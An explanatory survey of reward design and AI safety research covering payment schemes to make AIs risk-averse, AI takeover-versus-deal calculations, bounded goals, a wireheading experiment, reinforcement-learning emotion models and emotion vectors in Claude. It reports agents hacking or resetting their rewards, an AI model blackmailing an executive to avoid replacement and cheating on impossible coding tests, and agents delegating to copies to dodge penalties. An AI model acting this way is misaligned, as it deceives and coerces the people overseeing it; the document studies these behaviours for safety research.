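One of the suggested training methods leaves the reward function unchanged. Humans pay the AI real money during training, let it see each payment and, after vetting, let it spend the money. Without discounting, the payment for a reward r is

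P = −(1/α) ln(1 − βr exp(αA))

where A is the AI's wealth before the payment and β is a scale that the trainer chooses. This makes the AI's utility rise by exactly βr at each step. Over an episode with return G, the steps add up to

u(final wealth) = u(starting wealth) + βG

so any policy with a higher expected return also has a higher expected utility.

If α is 0.01, β is 0.1 and the AI starts with no money, the first point of reward pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The payments must grow because each dollar adds less utility than the one before. A tenth point would need an infinite payment, so the method requires limits on rewards and wealth and a small enough β.

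If the AI can choose between a sure 4 points and an even chance of 7 points or nothing, the sure option has the higher expected return, 4 points against 3.5. But the sure option pays $51.08, while the gamble pays $60.20 on average. An AI that maximizes expected return therefore gives up about $9 on average to avoid the risk, as a CARA agent would.

But an AI that cared only about its reward and ignored the money would make the same choice. The payments add nothing to the reward, so training does not favour an AI that values money over one that values only reward, and the AI may never come to value money in the intended way. The method does not stop reward hacking either, since an AI that cheats on a task collects both the reward and the payment. Forethought accepts that trainers may reward cheating by mistake, but argues that an AI that cheats could in principle still be risk-averse.

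An agent also learns nothing about risk from the payments when the return can take only two values, such as pass or fail, because any agent that wants more money will try to pass. Penalising long answers or letting the agent bet on its own success would create intermediate values.

### Does risk aversion carry over to high stakes?

Developers can train an AI to be cautious with gambles over small sums, but they need that caution to carry over to decisions about taking over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on low stakes and tested it on astronomically high ones. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the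 model's internal activity as it ran to 39%. The effect partly persisted across 98 orders of magnitude in stakes, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote first-person statements describing the desired character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in their instructions. On test questions in an unfamiliar format, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original question format. Character training had no such advantage on two Gemma models, and the larger one was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer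 immediate rewards.

Both studies measured choices in hypothetical situations, and neither used the payment rule. They show that developers can shift what a model chooses in such situations, but they do not show how it would act with real resources.

Even with perfect training, no payment is large enough to win over an AI that thinks a takeover is 99.9% likely to succeed and payment only 99% likely to arrive. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, less confident systems, which could reveal their goals or help with safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so humans would lose the warning that a failed attempt gives. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment to reveal its bad intentions gives a similar warning without the damage.

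### Bounded goals and the pursuit of certainty

Capping an agent's reward doesn't limit how much effort it puts into securing that reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if a bin holds exactly 100 paperclips when the task ends, and 0 otherwise. It has made 100 and is 99% sure of its count. Counting again would make it 99.9% sure, and locking the room would make it 99.99% sure. The agent has no reason to make a 101st paperclip, but each precaution raises its expected reward, so if precautions carry no penalty, it takes them all and looks for more.

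The gains are tiny here, and a small penalty for effort would end the search for more precautions. If each precaution carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent counts again, for a gain of 0.009, but doesn't lock the room, for a gain of 0.0009. The problem is more serious when the goal has to stay met. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone disturbs the bin, and the agent gets its reward only if the count is still right after 1,000 days. Its chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A fortress that cuts the daily risk to 0.001% raises this to 99%, and that gain of 0.62 outweighs the penalty for a lot of effort.

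Effort penalties may also be easy to avoid. An agent penalised for effort could start a copy of itself without that penalty and let the copy build the fortress. Defenders of homeostatic goals reply that the first agent should be held responsible for whatever its copy does. This works only if the reward function counts the copy's actions as the agent's own, and if the agent cannot hide them.

Pihlakas's main safeguard is to give the agent many objectives at once. A fortress uses up materials and gets in other people's way, and if those things have target ranges too, the agent loses points as it pushes them out of range. With squared penalties, a deviation of 0.1 costs 0.01, enough to outweigh the gain of 0.009 from a second count. It would take a deviation of about 0.8 to outweigh the fortress's gain of 0.62. The argument therefore assumes that some objective measures the harm and that its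 penalty is large enough. An agent could still build a fortress out of something that nobody thought to measure. (A later section describes an experiment in which agents exploited a bounded signal more directly.)

Diminishing returns on protection could also stop the agent from devoting unlimited resources to it, but only if the designer treats protection as a separate objective. If the agent values protection only as a means of keeping the paperclips in the bin, the benefit of more protection still depends on how much it raises the probability that they stay there.

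CARA agents raise a different worry because their utility has a ceiling but no floor. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would turn down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might seem likely to seize power just to rule out disasters. Forethought also advises against giving a CARA agent the goal of maximizing welfare, because it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate.

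Forethought answers that these agents value softening a disaster almost as much as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% risk of disaster if the AI cooperates, and a rebellion with a 50% chance of success would cut that risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates and has a 51% chance of being paid, it can use the money to soften the disaster in 10.2% of cases, which leaves a 9.8% risk of a disaster it can't soften. That is slightly lower than the 10% risk from rebelling, so it cooperates. The calculation assumes that the payment still arrives and can buy something useful during a disaster. Otherwise, the AI would compare a 20% risk with a 10% risk and rebel.

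## A satiation reward that agents learned to reset

In the single-author preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested the idea that an agent should have little to gain from exploiting a reward whose total can never exceed a small fixed amount. The agents got a capped reward for meeting their needs, and some also had a button that set those needs to zero. Solving the task earned more than pressing the button ever could, yet almost none of the agents with the button learned to solve it.

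### Two tasks, three needs and a button

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, the collection of small grid worlds that Nguyen and Nguyen also used. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, the smallest layout listed in the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball behind the door within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. It receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T if it succeeds at step t, where T is the time limit, and zero if it fails.

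Metoyer added a homeostatic reward, equal to the drop in drive at each step. The agent has three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open), and each starts every episode at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Every need grows by a fixed amount per step, called the growth rate. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key resets the need to grasp to zero, and opening the door resets the need to open to zero. Ignoring growth, the reward is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for the first new view and 0.25 for the first pick-up. The agent can sense all three needs.

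MiniGrid has seven actions, and the last one, "done", normally has no effect in these tasks. In the runs with a button, "done" set all three needs to zero, so pressing it on the first step earned the full 0.75 at once. This is wireheading, because the agent changes the numbers that the reward function reads.

The agents learned with PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of moves, estimates each action's *advantage* (how much better it turned out than the agent expected), and makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, which was 20% here. A small bonus for randomness keeps the agent trying different actions. Most runs also used *advantage normalization*, which rescales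 the advantages in each small batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Why solving the task earns more

The rewards from a drive can never total more than its starting level, which here is 0.75. The button doesn't raise this cap. Suppose the growth rate is 1/160 and the agent presses at the start and again after its needs have grown for 16 steps. By then each need has risen to 0.1 and the drive to 0.03. The second press earns 0.03, but the agent has already lost 0.03 while its needs grew. With discounting, it ends up slightly worse off because the losses come first.

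An episode that ends in failure earns no task reward, so it can't earn more than 0.75 in total. In a DoorKey layout where the goal is 17 steps away, an agent that presses the button once and then walks to the goal earns 0.75 from its needs and, with γ = 0.99, about 0.82 from the task. It loses at most a few hundredths as its needs grow back, so its return is about twice the maximum for a failed episode.

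Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 sampled layouts of each task. On every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, at least one solution earned more than 0.75. In the settings with a button, the best solution for each layout earned at least 1.462. The best solutions pressed the button once at the start and sometimes again just before the goal. An exact calculation on a smaller, simplified grid also gave one or two presses.

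DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/20, where no agent had a button, came closest to being an exception. The needs grew so fast that the shortest path earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. On all 35, dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the return above the cap.

These checks came after the experiments, and Metoyer included the solutions with a second pick-up to close that gap. The timing matters little, because one solution above the cap is enough to prove the point for a layout. The checks also assume that the agent sees the whole grid, while the actual agents had a limited view. That limit can't explain why the agents with the button failed, because agents without it had the same view and learned to reach the DoorKey goal in about 20 steps, which is fast enough to beat the cap.

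### What the agents did

Each setting had 20 training runs of two million steps, with different random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in an average of at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Growth rate | Advantage normalization | Solved with button | Solved without button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
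| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. With the task reward alone and normalization on, they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. In DoorKey, the satiation reward with slow growth helped agents that couldn't reset it, but agents that could reset it did worse than those with no extra reward.

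The DoorKey agents with the button picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Most of their episodes ran close to the time limit. Their policies stayed nearly random. Median entropy, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, out of a maximum of 1.946 for seven actions. Without the button, it was between 0.07 and 1.14. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93% to 96% of the cap.

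The main finding is that these agents never learned the task. They did adjust how often they pressed the button to the growth rate, but it is only partly right to say that they "learned to reset". An agent that acts at random presses the button on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. The trained agents pressed less often than that at a growth rate of 1/160, on 6% to 10% of steps, and more often at 1/40, on 19% to 27% of steps.

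### A price on each press

Metoyer then deducted a cost for every press, in DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalization on:

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Episode length (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer expected PPO to be slower to stop and predicted that only 3 runs would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. But all 20 agents solved it, although 7 still pressed the button at least once per episode on average.

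An agent can earn at most 0.75 from the needs, but the total penalty for pressing has no limit. At 0.1 per press, a random agent's 91 presses add up to a penalty of 9.1, about twelve times the most it can earn from the needs. At 0.01 per press, the penalty is 0.91, and an agent can reduce that by pressing less often, as these agents did.

The penalty did not undo all the harm. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 60% with a penalty of 0.1 and 82% with a penalty of 1, compared with 90% for agents without a button. The experiment included no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which PPO recovers could be anywhere in that range.

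### Picking up the same key again and again

Some agents without a button found another exploit, which Metoyer calls farming. They dropped the key and picked it up again because every pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Farming exploits a badly chosen rule about events in the world, whereas the button changes the needs without any such event.

Wireheading and farming call for different remedies. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, classify wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and argue that preventing it requires a design in which agents can't control their reward signals. A better reward rule can be enough to prevent farming. When Metoyer replaced the satiation reward with one that counted each event only once per episode, none of 20 agents farmed and all solved DoorKey.

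Farming became more common as the needs grew faster. With normalization on, it occurred in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. If the agent drops the key and picks it up on the next step, it earns the square of the growth rate for the pick-up. That is 0.00004 at 1/160 and 0.0011 at 1/30, or 28 times as much. The loop gains nothing overall, because the agent loses the same amount on the step before, and the needs to explore and to open keep growing in the meantime. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents' satiation rewards added up to between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode, so they would have done better to go to the goal.

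Advantage normalization may explain how such tiny rewards can steer an agent. If a batch contains no success and its advantages are all 0.001 or −0.001, in equal numbers, rescaling turns them into 1 and −1. At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 agents farmed with normalization on, and none of 20 did with it off. Metoyer advises against turning it off, because agents trained that way on the task reward alone never learned DoorKey. Turning it off also doesn't always prevent farming. When each event earned a fixed bonus with no cap, all 20 agents farmed without normalization, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

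In KeyCorridor, farming was temporary. At a growth rate of 1/20, the typical agent peaked at 28 key pick-ups per episode, compared with 6 for agents that had only the task reward. By the end of training, median pick-ups were below two per episode and every agent solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm.

### A possible explanation for the failure

Metoyer suggests a mechanism but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses the button often enough to collect most of the cap, so it mostly learns from the satiation reward when to press. These frequent rewards would then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and eventually failed, only 7 had made any real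 progress before their success rate declined.

The button also takes away the help that the satiation reward would otherwise give. Without the button, the first pick-up earns about 0.25. If the agent pressed the button seven steps earlier, at a growth rate of 1/160, the need to grasp is only 0.044 and picking up the key earns 0.002. But agents with only the task reward, which never had this help, solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs, while agents with the button solved it in none, so the button must also do some other damage.

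Normalization may be part of the cause, since it sets the size of the goal reward relative to the rewards for pressing. The DoorKey runs don't show whether it is, because agents with the button still failed with normalization off, but so did agents with only the task reward.

### The agent and the television

A curiosity agent can get stuck in a similar way. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, but those that also earned a curiosity reward for wrong predictions typically learned to reach it every time.

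Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents couldn't learn to predict the next picture, so switching channels kept earning them a curiosity reward. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

Both the button and the television let an agent produce rewards that don't help with the task. But the curiosity reward has no cap, so watching television may be the best policy. If every switch earned 0.02, switching forever with γ = 0.99 would be worth 2, twice the reward for the goal. The cap on the button's reward rules this out, which is why Metoyer attributes the failure to the learner.

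Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by changing what counts as interesting. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a method that ignores anything the agent can't influence. The method works for a television that changes by itself but fails once the agent has a remote control. Agents with rewards based on visit counts avoided noisy televisions in MiniGrid, but counting visits is impractical in environments with very many states.

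### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were not supported. One, a formula for how tempting farming would be, implied that lowering γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 agents farming, but 7 did, as many as before. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they first find the goal. Starting agents in the goal room early in training should then have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

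The satiation reward also gave no exploration benefit beyond rewarding the key and the door. Making the needs grow, which might have created useful urgency, didn't speed up learning. At a growth rate of 1/160, agents first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 when the needs didn't grow. Agents with only the need to explore solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/640 and in none at 1/160. Agents given a simple bonus for views that were new or rare in the episode solved it in 17 runs. The satiation reward's earlier advantage thus came mainly from subgoals the designer had written by hand.

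Readers can check that the prediction files for the last three rounds match the published fingerprints, but they have only Metoyer's word that the files existed before training began.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments show that a standard learner can fail on a capped reward even when the best policy under that reward solves the task. They therefore do not contradict Pihlakas's claim that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour, but a weaker incentive gives little protection if the agent never gets near the best policy.

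The most informative replication would vary PPO's bonus for randomness. The failed policies were close to maximum randomness, and every run used the same bonus. If a smaller bonus restored learning, the failure would be largely due to tuning. If agents still failed with other bonuses, learning rates and network sizes, and with a different algorithm such as DQN, the problem would be much more general. A further test would make the button work only in certain places, since real systems may not let agents reset at every step without penalty.

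A replication should also fix a bug that kept the program from registering door openings during the first episode in each of its 16 parallel environments. The code is public, and the original runs took about 16 hours in total on a single desktop-class computer.

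## Emotions as readings of an agent's internal signals

Metoyer's agents learned from their satiation reward, so changing that reward changed what they did. Researchers who model emotions often instead take a number the agent already computes, such as its temporal difference error, and name it after an emotion. Unless the designer also feeds that number back into learning, naming it does not affect the agent's behaviour.

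### A map of emotions in learning agents

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers and sorts their emotion models by what triggers an emotion, which emotions the agent has, and what those emotions change.

Some models tie emotions to needs such as food, just as homeostatic agents tie rewards to them. Others use *appraisal*, psychologists' term for judging how an event relates to one's goals, for example whether it is new, harmful or something one can cope with. Designers can connect needs or appraisals to the agent's value estimates or to its predictions of the next state.

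Some models use a list of basic emotions, such as joy, fear and anger. Psychologists disagree about which emotions are basic, and their lists range from 2 to 18 entries. Other models place every emotion on a few scales, usually *valence* (how pleasant it is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). Anger and disgust are hard to tell apart on these scales.

In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens describes three ways an emotion can affect an agent's choices: it can change the values of actions, a setting such as how randomly the agent acts, or the reward the agent learns from. (Moods that change the reward have their own section.) Broekens adds that an emotion with no effect on learning can still be useful. People know what it is like to be afraid while learning, so a robot may be easier to understand if it shows fear when its own learning signals correspond to fear.

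### Joy and hope in a corridor

Jacobs worked out such a model in his master's thesis, *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions* (2013). Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ with reward r,

joy = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the action leads to s′. The first bracket is the temporal difference error without a discount factor, and the second makes the signal stronger when the outcome was unlikely. A negative result counts as distress. Hope is simply the value of the current state, V(s), and a negative value counts as fear.

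Suppose the maze is a corridor of three squares with food worth 1 at the end. A move forward works 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. All values start at 0. After each move, the agent calculates joy and then corrects its estimate by half of the temporal difference error. Eventually the food disappears.

| Trip | Hope in the last square | Joy on entering the last square | Joy on reaching the food's place |
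|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| After many trips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First trip without food | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Second trip without food | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Third trip without food | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

On the first trip, the food is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 and joy is 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. The last square then has a value of 0.5, so on the second trip the agent gets some joy from entering that square and only half as much joy from the food as before. After many trips, every square has a value of 1, joy is zero, and hope is at its maximum in every square.

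When the food disappears, the agent has a distress of 0.2 at the end of the corridor, and its hope then fades from trip to trip. It doesn't become afraid, because fear requires an expected penalty and the agent's values never drop below zero. If the agent received a penalty of 1 at the end of the corridor often enough, the last square's value would approach −1. If the penalty then stopped, each harmless visit would halve the fear.

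### Comparison with people and animals

Jacobs and colleagues ran simulations of an agent collecting rewards in a maze and compared the signals with findings from psychology:

- Infants show distress and pleasure in their first months, but fear usually appears only at seven or eight months. In the simulations, joy and distress likewise appeared before hope and fear.
- People and animals respond less to a reward as it is repeated, which psychologists call *habituation*. The agent's joy declined in the same way.
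- Fear of a signal fades when the harm it used to announce stops coming. This is *extinction*, and the agent's fear faded too, by a mechanism that Jacobs and colleagues compare to new learning.
- Unexpected outcomes cause stronger emotions. When the results of actions were more random, joy and distress were more intense.

The maze experiments did not confirm a further prediction, that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy or distress more intense. The formula does produce this pattern for joy in the corridor, where the food brings the most joy on the first trip, when hope is zero. The problem may therefore lie in how the experiments varied expectations.

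The successes are less impressive than they look, because the formulas make several of them almost inevitable. If all values start at zero, hope cannot appear until a first error changes one of them. The factor 1 − P partly builds in the effect of randomness. In the corridor, lowering P from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the joy of the first meal from 0.2 to 0.5, although the food is the same. If the agent knows that its moves never fail, P is 1 and even the first meal brings no joy. The simulations show that the labels are consistent with some well-known findings, but other formulas might fit those findings equally well.

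Broekens acknowledges this problem. His example is "control", an appraisal that a designer could define as the difference in value between the current state and the next one, or as the difference between the best and worst states the agent could reach next. He considers both definitions equally plausible. He therefore wants psychologists and computer scientists to agree on standard tests, such as whether a fear signal shows extinction, and to accept the results even when they dislike the label.

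### Fear as a simulated loss

Defining hope and fear as the value of a state soon proved problematic. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker argue in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these emotions require anticipation, so the agent must have a model of its world and simulate what could happen next. In their account, fear is a negative temporal difference error that the agent predicts.

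The two definitions give different results for an agent on a ledge. Suppose its next step has a 99% chance of reaching a goal worth 1 and a 1% chance of causing a fall worth −9. The ledge's value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9, so under the older definition the agent has plenty of hope and no fear. Under the newer one, simulating the fall produces an error of −9 − 0.9 = −9.9, and simulating the goal produces an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The agent can therefore have hope and fear at the same time, which isn't possible when both depend on a single value.

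If the agent multiplies each of these errors by its probability, hope and fear both come to 0.099 and cancel out. They always cancel when value estimates are correct, because the average error is then zero. A useful fear signal therefore has to keep bad outcomes separate from good ones.

### Are all emotions temporal difference errors?

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, makes a much bolder claim. He argues that all emotions, in animals and people too, are manifestations of temporal difference processing. He first lists five features that define an emotion and then argues that the assessment of a temporal difference error shares them:

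| Feature of an emotion | Counterpart in learning |
|---|---|
| It is a reaction to an event, real or imagined | The error follows a change of state |
| It is a positive or negative experience | The error has a sign |
| It has its basis in bodily sensations | Pain, taste and similar sensations supply the reward |
| It gives feedback | The error corrects a value estimate |
| It involves a change in future behaviour | Corrected values lead to different choices |

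Joy and distress are errors about what has just happened, and hope and fear are errors that arise while imagining what might happen. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son looking into a deep ravine while his mother held him. The boy didn't think about falling, so he wasn't afraid. His mother imagined the fall, which would make her situation drastically worse, so she felt fear and held him firmly. On this theory, the simulated loss changes her values, and that change produces both the fear and the firmer grip, so the fear itself doesn't cause her to hold on.

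The same idea could explain several other observations. Babies show distress before they show fear because they can't yet anticipate. Brooding on bad events is painful because every imagined loss produces a real error. A depressed person may do nothing because every option seems to make things worse.

The definition also rules out many states that people commonly call emotions. Surprise is excluded because it is neither positive nor negative in itself, and mood because it is not a reaction to a single event. Pain and disgust at a foul taste are fixed signals that feed into the reward. Rage, sexual drive and the startle response are hardwired reactions, which Broekens calls proto-emotions. These exclusions make the theory easier to defend, but they at least partly affect surprise, disgust and anger, three of the six basic emotions on the psychologist Paul Ekman's well-known list. Broekens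 sees the strictness as an advantage because it gives the theory clear boundaries that others can examine.

### Blame, other people and certainty

Emotions that involve blame are harder to explain this way. Suppose someone's favourite vase breaks and its loss lowers the value of their situation by 1. They may feel guilty towards the rest of the family if they dropped it, angry if a guest did, and sad if the wind blew it over. The prediction error can be −1 in all three cases. Appraisal theories distinguish these emotions by who was responsible, and a single number can't represent that.

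Broekens agrees that guilt takes more than a value estimate. A person also has to recognise that others exist, imagine being in their place, see themselves as a cause of the harm and judge how bad it is. These abilities would determine which events make the person's situation worse, but the resulting change would still be a temporal difference error. He also says that an emotion's motivating force comes from its valence and intensity, so a particular emotion does not necessarily lead to a particular behaviour.

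This reply preserves the claim that emotions share a core, but it doesn't explain why guilt often leads to an apology and anger to an accusation. The explanation has to come from the person's beliefs about who did what. In his paper on open challenges, Broekens himself recommends starting with joy, distress, hope, fear, relief, disappointment and boredom. He considers pride, shame and anger harder because ordinary reinforcement learning agents have no concept of an agent responsible for something.

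The theory accounts for certainty better. In many appraisal theories, joy is about something that has happened and hope is about something that might. Broekens makes the same distinction by whether the agent experiences the change or imagines it. Relief then corrects an earlier fear, as when someone who feared a bad exam result gets a good one, and disappointment corrects an earlier hope.

However, the theory has trouble explaining why people dread a bad event that is certain to happen. According to Broekens, a person feels no fear of an imagined state if its value is already fully incorporated into the steps leading up to it. Yet many people who have known about a painful operation for weeks, and so have had time to adjust their expectations, dread it until it starts. Broekens could reply that their expectations have not fully adjusted, so imagining the operation produces a new error each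 time. But if people learn from imagined errors as they do from real ones, those errors should shrink with repetition, and long periods of brooding should end on their own. The theory needs to explain why brooding often persists.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

In the maze, researchers defined joy before the agent took its first step. In a language model, nobody writes such a formula, so researchers look for patterns in the network's activity that correspond to emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic:

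1. They took 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
2. They recorded the network's activity, a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, as the model processed the stories. They averaged it over each story from the 50th token (word or word part) onward.
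3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of activity that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in the network's activity. If the activity were just two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for desperate stories and (2, 5) across all emotions, the "desperate" vector would be the difference, (1, 0). Researchers can measure how far the activity points in this direction at any moment, and they can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the activity or subtracting one while the model works.

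The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" reading was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical. The two main dimensions along which the vectors differed also correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since even simple representations of words might show a similar structure.

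### What steering did

The first steering test measured preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. They then steered the model with an emotion vector while it read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

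Two other tests put the model under pressure. In one, it acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which gave it the means to blackmail him. In the other, it had to write code for tests that were impossible to pass legitimately, such as adding up 100,000 numbers about five times as fast as the standard function. The tests used evenly spaced numbers, so a program could pass by checking a few of them and applying a shortcut formula. Such a program would give wrong answers for many other lists, so writing one is reward hacking.

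The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive in this scenario and how often it cheated on the adding task. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the network's activity.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
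| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model. The final version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test and never chose blackmail in it.

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effect didn't simply depend on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Moderate steering towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it without leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts.

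However, steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who was wrong, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with strong "loving" steering it called the supposed ability a gift.

The most worrying result for monitoring may be that the model's writing did not always reveal the change. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but with "desperate" steering the model cheated on the adding task in calm, methodical prose. Studies of a model's words alone would miss the effect of "desperate" steering. *AI with Emotions* (2025), for example, compared how several models express emotions of different valence and arousal, with the acknowledged limitation that only their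 behaviour and speech could be observed.

### How much the vectors explain

The steering results are strong evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues stress that many other processes contribute to blackmail and cheating. They also note that the vectors come from stories the model wrote and probably still reflect some peculiarities of those stories.

The researchers also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they work the same way for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The researchers then trained a detector to find a speaker's emotion even when the text did not express it. It did well on the test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods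 miss. The model can also draw on earlier text at any point, so it could seem consistently sad without staying in one state.

The evidence from reading the vectors is weaker than the evidence from steering. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with 12 emotions, but replaced the language model's activity with averages of fixed word vectors, which don't reflect word order or context. This method identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common one. A story about grief can avoid the word and still mention tears and a funeral, so detecting an emotion in stories that never name it does not show that a model represents more about that emotion than the meanings of words. The test had to use new stories because Anthropic had not released the originals. It does not challenge the steering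 results, and the painkiller example is also harder to explain by word averages, since only the dose changed.

In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation all at once. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) argues that Claude's vectors influence its output without this reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the best current evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

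### Readings and feelings

The maze model and the study of Claude both measure quantities inside a system and name the reading after an emotion. In the maze model, joy is a scaled temporal difference error, so its connection to reward is clear. The connection is unknown in Claude, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not compare the "desperate" vector with rewards or temporal difference errors. The vector's reading rose as the model kept failing the coding tests and dropped when its cheating solution passed. This resembles distress followed by relief, but the model may simply have learned from human writing how people react to repeated failure.

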